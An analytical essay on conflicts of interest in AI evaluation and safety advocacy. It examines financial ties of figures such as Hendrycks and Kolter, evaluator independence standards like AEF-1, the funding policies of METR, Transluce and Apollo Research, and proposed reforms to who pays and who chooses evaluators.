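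Individual reports are only weak evidence on whether financial ties change judgement. SecureBio published criticism of GPT-5.5 although OpenAI had covered its costs, so payment does not always stop an evaluator from criticising a model. Finding out whether payment made the report less critical would require comparing it with an unpaid team's report on the same model, produced with the same access.

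### How to test AI evaluators

A convincing study could use a design like that of the Gujarat study. A neutral organisation would prepare several versions of a model and plant known weaknesses in some of them, such as a safeguard that fails when a user words a request in a certain way. For biology, the protected information could be an invented procedure for growing a harmless microbe, so nobody would handle anything dangerous. The planted weaknesses would replace the repeat readings, because the researchers would already know what an evaluator ought to find.

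The researchers would then assign evaluators at random to one of two arrangements. In one, the developer would pay the fee and decide whether to hire the evaluator again. In the other, a central fund would pay the same fee and allocate the next job by lot. Both groups would have the same access and time. The researchers would count how many planted weaknesses each evaluator reported, and reviewers who did not know who had paid would grade how serious each report made the weaknesses sound. Only the source of the money and the hope of future work would differ, so a gap between the groups would show the effect of depending on the developer.

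The number of evaluations needed to detect a bias depends on its size. Suppose evaluators who depend on the developer miss or play down 29% of weaknesses and others 5%, a gap about as large as the one in Gujarat. A study would then need roughly 40 independent evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the figures were 29% and 20%, it would need about 360 in each group, which would be very hard to arrange in a field of a few hundred specialists. A small study that found no difference would therefore rule out only a large bias.

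Evaluators might also behave better if they knew that researchers were checking them. In Gujarat, the researchers did not tell auditors at the comparison factories that anyone might repeat their readings. This would be harder to keep secret among AI evaluators, many of whom know one another.

Researchers cannot randomly assign shares in testing companies to people who lobby for laws, so they would need a different method to study advocates. They could ask a large group of experts every few months how likely it is that an AI model will give a novice serious help with a biological weapon by a certain date, and record when anyone gains or gives up a stake. If people's estimates rose after they acquired shares, while those of similar experts with the same evidence did not, critics would have much better support than they have now. The study would have to run for years, because few experts gain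 or give up such a stake in any one year.

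## Divestment, unpaid roles and recusal by individuals

Nobody has measured how owning shares in a testing company affects an advocate's judgement, so advocates with shares have had to choose a remedy without knowing how large the problem is. Some have given up their shares, some have worked for a token salary or recused themselves from certain decisions, and others have only disclosed their shares publicly.

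### Hendrycks after the divestment

Giving up his Gray Swan shares dealt with the most obvious conflict, because the formula for an advocate's gain from a mandate comes to zero when the advocate holds no shares.

In July 2024, Gray Swan announced only that Hendrycks had decided to divest. The best evidence that he did so is what he told Goldman that November about his new advisory role at Scale AI: "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." This would include Gray Swan if he was still advising it at the time, but it is his own account.

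Gray Swan did not say how he would dispose of the shares. Selling them for cash would have ended his financial interest at once. Selling them for payments that depended on Gray Swan's later success would have preserved that interest, and giving them to the Center for AI Safety would have transferred it to the charity he runs.

Hendrycks also kept a working relationship with the company. Gray Swan wrote that it looked forward to his "continued contributions to our products and services", which seems to mean more than lending his name. He published research with two of his co-founders the following year. If Gray Swan's tests became the industry standard, he would share the credit, and he may not want to see his friends' company fail. The statement also did not rule out a later grant of shares or a paid job. He could have removed most of that concern by promising to accept neither for, say,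 five years.

These remaining ties are much weaker than equity, and many academics have similar ones with companies that use their work. The divestment was a good remedy for the financial conflict but only a partial one for the conflict as a whole, because he kept advising a testing company while campaigning for a testing law. He would have lost little by stepping down from the advisory post until the legislature had voted.

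It is unclear whether Hendrycks still advises Gray Swan. On 18 November 2026 he spoke at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the moderator said he had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. The article does not name the companies or explain why he stopped.

His role at Gray Swan would be relevant to his proposal that day for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. During the pause, developers could keep selling access to their existing models and work on fixing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Gray Swan sells help with fixing jailbreaks. But a pause would also mean fewer new models to test before release, so it might not raise the company's sales.

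### A dollar a year from xAI and twelve from Scale AI

At other companies, Hendrycks has instead taken almost no money from the start. When he became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, he told TIME that he was taking a $1 salary and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest.

That spring, before Hendrycks joined xAI, the Center for AI Safety had warned in its newsletter that a new AI company run by Musk would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. Hendrycks emailed a senior xAI employee to ask how the company would approach safety, and that exchange led to the job. He stood by the warning after joining.

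Because xAI paid him only a token salary, it could not influence him by threatening his income, and he could not profit from its growth. But the role still gave him access to a leading developer and some chance of changing what it did, and he might have hesitated to attack the company in public for fear of losing either. In return, xAI could point to a well-known safety advocate among its advisers. During the fight over SB 1047, his xAI role and his Gray Swan shares gave him opposing incentives, because xAI was the kind of developer that would have had to pay for the bill's audits.

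In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers and sells evaluations. Goldman reported that he again took no equity and that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

Scale appointed Hendrycks about six weeks after the governor vetoed SB 1047, so the post itself could not have affected his campaign for the bill. But he said that he and Scale had already been working together on research and model evaluation for a year, which covers the whole life of the bill. In March 2024, the center and Scale released a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, including biology, as part of this partnership. Selling his Gray Swan shares did not change his relationship with Scale, which also stood to gain from more testing. Research partnerships like this one, with no reported payment to him, are common in the field, and nobody in the July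 dispute seems to have raised it.

An undated profile, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, lists Hendrycks as an adviser to both companies. If he was still advising xAI in the autumn of 2026, the tie was also awkward because the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, was campaigning about the risks of work at Anthropic, an xAI competitor. The center led a public statement about those risks on 18 November, the day of the DealBook panel. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed it. Anthropic launched its stock market flotation the next day. Without equity in xAI, Hendrycks would have gained no money from harm to Anthropic. But the center must have prepared the statement before 18 November, and a reader might reasonably want to know whether he was advising xAI at the time.

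He gave up his shares in 2024 after critics had found them, but in 2026 he left his advisory posts a few hours before he called for the pause.

### Zico Kolter at Gray Swan and OpenAI

Zico Kolter, another Gray Swan co-founder, joined OpenAI's board on 8 August 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks's divestment. OpenAI also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which at the time made recommendations on the most important safety decisions for all its projects (OpenAI, 2024).

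OpenAI's announcement disclosed the tie, describing Kolter as chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, "a startup specializing in AI safety and security". It did not mention a divestment or a recusal. Like Hendrycks's description of himself a month earlier, it left out "co-founder". Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, gives both titles.

In September 2024 OpenAI made Kolter the committee's chair and removed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, from the panel. Fortune (2024) wrote that Altman's removal was "seemingly" meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. If so, OpenAI dealt with Altman's conflict but left Kolter's in place. Altman's was clearly the larger, since he ran the company that the committee was supposed to check.

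In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, still named Kolter as the committee's chair. He also remained at Gray Swan, by then as chief scientist. His conflict of interest had grown because OpenAI had become a Gray Swan customer.

Kolter may have agreed privately to stay out of OpenAI's dealings with Gray Swan, as directors often do when their company deals with a business of their own. Outsiders cannot give him credit for an agreement they do not know about, but OpenAI could disclose any such agreement in a sentence.

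Recusal would work well for purchases, because someone else at OpenAI could decide whether to renew a contract with Gray Swan without loss to the committee. It would work badly for decisions about whether a model is safe to release, which may rest partly on Gray Swan's test results. If Kolter stepped aside each time they did, the committee would often lose its chair and much of its technical expertise. He would also have to judge whether OpenAI needs more outside testing, which would benefit Gray Swan even if someone else approved its contract. The Bradford Era (2024) quoted him as saying, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing". That view is sensible, but it also fits his financial interest in outside testing.

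Divestment would therefore suit Kolter better than recusal, because his job on the committee requires him to make decisions that affect testing companies. He would still be a senior figure at Gray Swan, which publishes scores for models from OpenAI and its competitors. To remove that conflict, he would have to leave either OpenAI or Gray Swan.

### Paul Christiano's recusal

OpenAI has announced at least one recusal. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and Kolter's committee. He was also a senior adviser at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. A footnote to the foundation's announcement said that in his government role he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

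The second half of that promise is more useful. If Christiano had recused himself only from tests of OpenAI's models, he could still have helped the government evaluate competitors' models, and a harsh report on one of those models might benefit OpenAI.

Christiano's recusal is a serious loss for CAISI, however. The same announcement praised his work evaluating advanced models in government, which is the work he will now have to avoid. Specialists are scarce, so CAISI will not easily replace him. The footnote also does not settle whether he could help write a guideline on how to test any model for biological misuse. Such a guideline is not specifically about OpenAI and does not evaluate a model, but OpenAI would care a great deal about its contents.

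### Ian Hogarth's investments

Ian Hogarth had more holdings to deal with than Hendrycks or Kolter. He was a technology investor with stakes in dozens of AI start-ups when the British government appointed him in June 2023 to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Two months earlier he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build very powerful AI.

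The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that Hogarth had agreed from the start of his appointment to measures to manage potential conflicts of interest, under its oversight. These included selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) or safety tools for them.

This rule covered bias in both directions, since it applied to shares in developers and in companies like Gray Swan. It put a government department in charge of the process, whereas Hendrycks chose his own remedy.

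The words "personal" and "building" limit the rule. Hogarth had co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm, and a fund's investments are not personal holdings in the ordinary sense. A start-up that builds products on top of another company's model might also gain or lose from the taskforce's advice. Selling every such stake would have meant leaving his profession, and few investors would take a temporary public post on those terms. A government that wants advice from people who know the industry will probably have to accept some remaining ties and publish them.

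### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and most of these cases involve some. It is meant to help listeners allow for the speaker's financial interest, but a well-known experiment suggests it can backfire.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a series of jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from another student, the adviser, who had examined the jar closely. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, but estimators were told this in only one of them.

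| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

The incentive alone raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4, and disclosing it raised them by about another $4. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators earned less when the incentive was disclosed than when it was kept secret, and advisers earned more.

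Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, and that they may also feel it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned.

If advocates behave the same way, a legislator who learns that a witness owns shares in a testing company should discount his warning by more than seems natural. But the experiment probably makes disclosure look worse than it is in a legislative hearing, because the advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to protect and nobody was there to contradict them. Hendrycks spoke under his own name, in front of opponents who had strong reasons to check his claims.

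Later experiments support that distinction. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and gave better advice as a result. Roughly the same thing happened with Gray Swan, where Hendrycks gave up his shares once the public knew about them.

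It also matters who discloses a conflict. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the information came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A legislator might therefore make better use of a disclosure in a committee's written analysis than of one from a witness in front of her.

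### California's lobbying rules

In 2024, California's Political Reform Act did not require Hendrycks or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to report his stake in Gray Swan. This is because the Act requires organisations that employ lobbyists to register and file quarterly reports on the bills they tried to influence and the money they spent, but not on their leaders' private investments.

The Act treats public officials differently. Legislators must file a yearly statement of their economic interests, including investments of $2,000 or more in businesses connected to the state. If Senator Wiener had owned part of a testing company that did business in California, he would have had to declare it. The director of a group that helped him write the bill had no such obligation, although the director may well have had more influence on its technical clauses than most of the legislators who voted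 on it.

The legislature could close this gap without a new agency. Committee staff already record each bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents. They could also ask every sponsor whether its directors or senior staff own part of a business that the bill would require or strongly encourage companies to pay, and print the answer in the bill analysis. Hendrycks would have had to answer yes before the July hearing, which was two weeks before Gray Swan's launch.

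Organised opponents and experts who testify should answer the same question, and it should also cover businesses the bill would hurt financially. A rule that applied only to sponsors would have revealed Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan but not Fei-Fei Li's interest in her AI start-up.

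## Independence rules for evaluation organisations

Evaluators have also written voluntary conflict-of-interest rules for themselves, which deal mainly with their ties to the developers they test. These rules would have done little to prevent the 2024 dispute, which arose because a testing company's co-founder was campaigning for a bill.

### The AEF-1 standard

The main shared standard is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators know which pressures they face, so it makes sense for them to draft such rules, but they have little reason to adopt a rule that their own organisations would fail.

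AEF-1 comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of its provisions in order to criticise them. The main ones on independence are:

- The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
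- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including any shares in the evaluator that a competitor of the developer holds.
- The evaluator must answer whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Only the rule on control forbids a relationship outright. If a rival of OpenAI owned a tenth of an evaluator, the evaluator could still test OpenAI's models and comply with AEF-1 by disclosing the shareholding. Control is also a high bar. A developer that supplies a third of an evaluator's income can seriously harm it by leaving, but few people would say the developer controls it.

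### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several large developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the call and sets five conditions, which are stricter than AEF-1 in several ways.

- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, or do other significant business with it. The evaluator should have full editorial control, disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on its findings.
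- **Variety.** Each developer should use several evaluators, who can report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers may redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A developer should not sue an evaluator over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator should be confident of keeping its funding after reaching them.
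- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see.

The ban on other business would most affect companies like Gray Swan, which sells attack and defence tools to most leading developers and so probably could not be embedded in any of them. SecureBio licenses tests to several developers, and Anthropic named it in October as one of its evaluators. Whether the ban would allow this is less clear, because it depends on how large a licence must be to count as "significant" business.

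The exception for intellectual property is broad. Anthropic made its redactions in November on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. That reason arguably fits the exception, so a developer could comply with the rule's wording and still leave readers without the best evidence.

Earlier terms gave evaluators less control over what they published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but METR did not have the full editorial control that the letter calls for. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

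The letter is also advocacy by people who could benefit from it. It asks every leading developer to embed more than one evaluator. The heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis signed it, alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan who have no obvious business in evaluation. The signatories also want conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which comes close to asking for a law. Readers can see most of the interests involved because the letter lists each signatory's affiliation, but none of its five conditions would require evaluators to disclose such interests when they lobby.

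### How METR, Transluce and Apollo Research treat developers' money

Evaluators disagree about which money is safe to take. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees. It judges other ties by whether they would make a reasonable outsider trust its assessment less. This test can catch ties that a fixed list would miss. But METR's own staff have to judge how the outsider would react, and people who trust their colleagues may imagine someone too forgiving.

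METR's rule on gifts covers donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of leading AI companies. METR also receives money from pooled funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy, whose managers choose the recipients. It is unclear whether the rule would apply if an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and its managers then chose METR. The rule also does not mention former employees, or investors who have never worked for a developer.

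Transluce accepts gifts from developers' employees and publishes the share of its revenue that they provide. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unconditional, and the companies themselves paid nothing. If Transluce had followed METR's rule that year, its other supporters would have had to give 61% more to make up the difference.

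Transluce received about five times as much from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's, and its finances would suffer if Anthropic's staff stopped donating. A reader of a Transluce report on an OpenAI model should know both facts, even though employees who donate to an evaluator may well want it to be tough on everyone, including their own employer. Under the policy, Transluce must disclose with each set of results whether it has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

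The 38% figure may understate how much of Transluce's income comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in January with valuable shares and donated in February would not be counted.

Apollo Research takes almost the opposite view from METR. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and it refuses grants or investments from them. The reasoning seems to be that a fee pays for defined work, whereas a gift has no clear price and leaves the recipient hoping for another. However, charging fees also gives the evaluator an incentive to keep its clients. Apollo published these norms two months before it became a for-profit company, and the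 ban on investments matters more now that it has shareholders.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Takes none | Allowed, but no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Generally charges market rates |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them and publishes the share | Not covered in its published norms |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | Accepts it and discloses it in the research | Not covered in its published norms |
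| Staff with a financial interest in the developer | Reduces or discloses the conflict | Keeps them off the evaluation if the interest is significant | Keeps them off the evaluation |

METR has the strictest policy on cash, while Transluce's policy gives outsiders the most information. METR lists its main donors without amounts, so readers cannot tell how much funding it would lose if one left. It could publish the percentage of its funding that comes from each main donor without changing whom it takes money from.

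### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's November post on the forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December 2026 that the standard is full of loopholes. Some of his complaints are weak, such as that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages when medical journals' standards take one, or that a third of its references are to its authors' own work. His objections to particular clauses are much stronger.

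On employment, AEF-1's checklist covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses those who have just left or hope to join. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published two weeks before Anthropic launched its stock market flotation. He says one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, since a job candidate is not an employee. His evidence is a link to the disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR apparently disclosed the talks without being prompted by the checklist.

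The example therefore shows a weak checklist rather than a cover-up. A less scrupulous evaluator could have answered "No" and said nothing more. Disclosure was still a poor remedy, because readers could not see most of the key evidence and had to rely on the evaluators' judgement. Removing the person from the assessment would have been safer. California's AB 1405 will forbid such talks during a covered audit, though METR's assessment probably would not count as one.

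Bak-Coleman gives two examples of people who worked for a developer and later helped evaluate it. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his old job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI credited him in its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model's behaviour on mental health.

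People reading an evaluation should not have to search the evaluators' websites to learn who used to pay them. Bak-Coleman found Cunningham's move and Hewitt's consulting on their own websites. Neither man hid his past, and Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that either went easy on OpenAI.

The forum could reply that AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose any relevant potential conflict, which would cover job talks and recent employment. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question on the checklist would catch them. This matters because busy people tend to answer only the questions on a form. Adding "or in the past four years, or in current negotiations" to one question would fix most of the problem.

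AEF-1 is also weak on evaluators' ties to a developer's competitors. Its rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so Anthropic could control an evaluator that tests OpenAI without breaking that rule. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026.

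Goodfire announced the investment and OpenAI announced the assessment, so both relationships were public. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them with its findings. Bak-Coleman accepts that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear which way the investment would push Goodfire's judgement. Anthropic might like a rival's models to look dangerous, but as a shareholder it would also benefit if Goodfire kept OpenAI as a satisfied client.

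Bak-Coleman notes that American heart specialists already let guideline panel members with ties to a company that makes a competing product join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator could similarly let someone with a tie to a competitor explain a technical point while others decide the report's conclusions.

Bak-Coleman's objection about relatives is fair but harder to address. AEF-1's rules on shareholdings extend to spouses, partners and dependants. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, while their father invests in the developer and funds the evaluator through a charity. No question on the checklist would catch this. A rule could easily add parents and siblings. Close friends would be harder to cover, because in a field of a few hundred specialists a strict rule could disqualify a large proportion of them. Gyges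 would hold METR's staff to accountants' standards on personal ties, which are stricter than AEF-1's.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does nothing about an evaluator's hope of future access, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The letter's condition on retaliation partly addresses access, but a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back can always give another reason. The rule on donors would be easier to improve. An evaluator could ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income whether they own shares in a developer, and publish the answer, though some donors would refuse and give their money elsewhere.

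The letter's signatories concede part of Bak-Coleman's case. They call their list of conditions "not comprehensive" and write that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Even with better disclosure, developers could still choose their evaluators and, in many cases, pay them. A pooled fund would break the link between a developer and the evaluator's income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for new funding on the grounds that many evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they test.

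Pooling developers' payments could make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. In the hypothetical market used earlier, ten developers each pay $1 million a year. An evaluator with a fifth of that market has two clients, so if one leaves after a harsh report, it loses $1 million, half of its income. If all ten developers instead paid into one fund that gave the evaluator a fifth of the money, it would lose only $200,000 when a developer stopped contributing. It would lose nothing if the law made contributions compulsory.

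The main drawback of a pooled fund is that evaluators come to depend on whoever runs it. If developers had seats on the fund's board, they could agree to avoid an evaluator they all disliked, which they could not easily do while each hired its own evaluator.

A third party could also assign evaluators, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. In AI the main drawback would be a poor match between evaluator and task, especially in biology. Suppose six organisations can competently test a model for biological misuse. Two sell the developer other services, one helped to filter its training data, and one has a rival developer among its shareholders. If the rules exclude all four, the evaluator is picked at random from the remaining two, and the developer has a good idea of which it will be. Looser rules would leave more organisations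 to pick from but would allow some of these conflicts.

Bans on selling other services to the same client address a different pressure, since an evaluator that earns $200,000 from testing a model and $2 million from protecting it has a strong reason not to upset the customer. Since 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The drawback of such bans is that specialists may choose the more profitable business. If Gray Swan had to pick between selling security tools to developers and evaluating their models, it would probably keep the tools, and evaluation would lose some of the people best at breaking models.

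Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposals focus on how deeply an auditor can look, with four levels of assurance ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Deeper checking makes auditors more independent because they rely less on the developer's word. Its main drawback is the expense of permanent access and specialist staff. Auditors who spend years inside one company may also grow close to it. And a developer paying for continuous checks would be a far more valuable client than one paying for a single audit, so the highest level could increase the auditor's financial dependence unless someone else paid.

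Of these reforms, I would expect a pooled fund with compulsory contributions to do the most about leniency, but it would need a law.

None of the reforms would reduce an evaluator's financial interest in more testing. A compulsory fund would give every evaluator a reason to lobby for larger contributions.

### The rules applied to Gray Swan in 2024

These rules all came after the dispute over SB 1047. Suppose they had existed in July 2024 and Gray Swan had adopted them all.

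Gray Swan would have passed AEF-1's test of control, since there is no evidence that any developer controlled it. The checklist's employment question might have revealed Hendrycks's role as safety adviser to xAI, if he had worked on an evaluation of a model from xAI or one of its competitors and if a $1 salary counts as working for a company. Transluce's policy might also have kept him off evaluations of xAI's models. The rules would therefore have been more likely to reveal his tie to xAI, which was already public, than the shares in Gray Swan that his critics objected to.

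Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan fell outside the specific rules. The rules from AEF-1, Transluce and Apollo Research all cover financial interests in developers or their competitors, but his shares were in the evaluator. The letter on embedded evaluators bars rewards that depend on an evaluator's findings, but Hendrycks stood to gain from a bill regardless of what Gray Swan found in any particular test.

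The general clauses come closer to covering this case. AEF-1 requires disclosure of potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation". If Gray Swan had published an alarming report on a model while its co-founder was citing such dangers to argue for SB 1047, a strict reader could say that the campaign was relevant. METR's test fits the case better, because a reasonable outsider might well trust the report less after learning about the shares and the campaign. But the dispute was about what Hendrycks told legislators and the public, and neither rule would have required Gray Swan to disclose anything without an evaluation report.

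Apollo Research's norms are unusual in covering contact with governments. Apollo promises to communicate truthfully with them and to base its policy proposals on its research. These promises do not require its staff to mention that Apollo might profit from a proposal. Apollo did disclose its interest when it argued for embedded evaluators in September 2026, which was good practice and went beyond its published norms.

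None of these rules expressly requires an evaluator to disclose that one of its owners is campaigning for a mandate. A short clause could require evaluators to publish the name of any director, senior employee or large shareholder who campaigns for or against a law that would affect demand for their services, and require those people to mention their stake whenever they speak about the law. The forum could add this clause to AEF-1. Governments could also recommend it through the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which offers guidance on third-party evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

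The clause would cost evaluators almost nothing, and non-profits should follow it too, since a mandate can bring them income and influence. Its weakness is that a company's disclosure may come too late. Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 two weeks before Gray Swan launched, when the company had no public presence and so could hardly have published a list of its owners' campaigns. Only the part of the clause that binds the campaigner personally would have required him to disclose his shares to the committee before the hearing.
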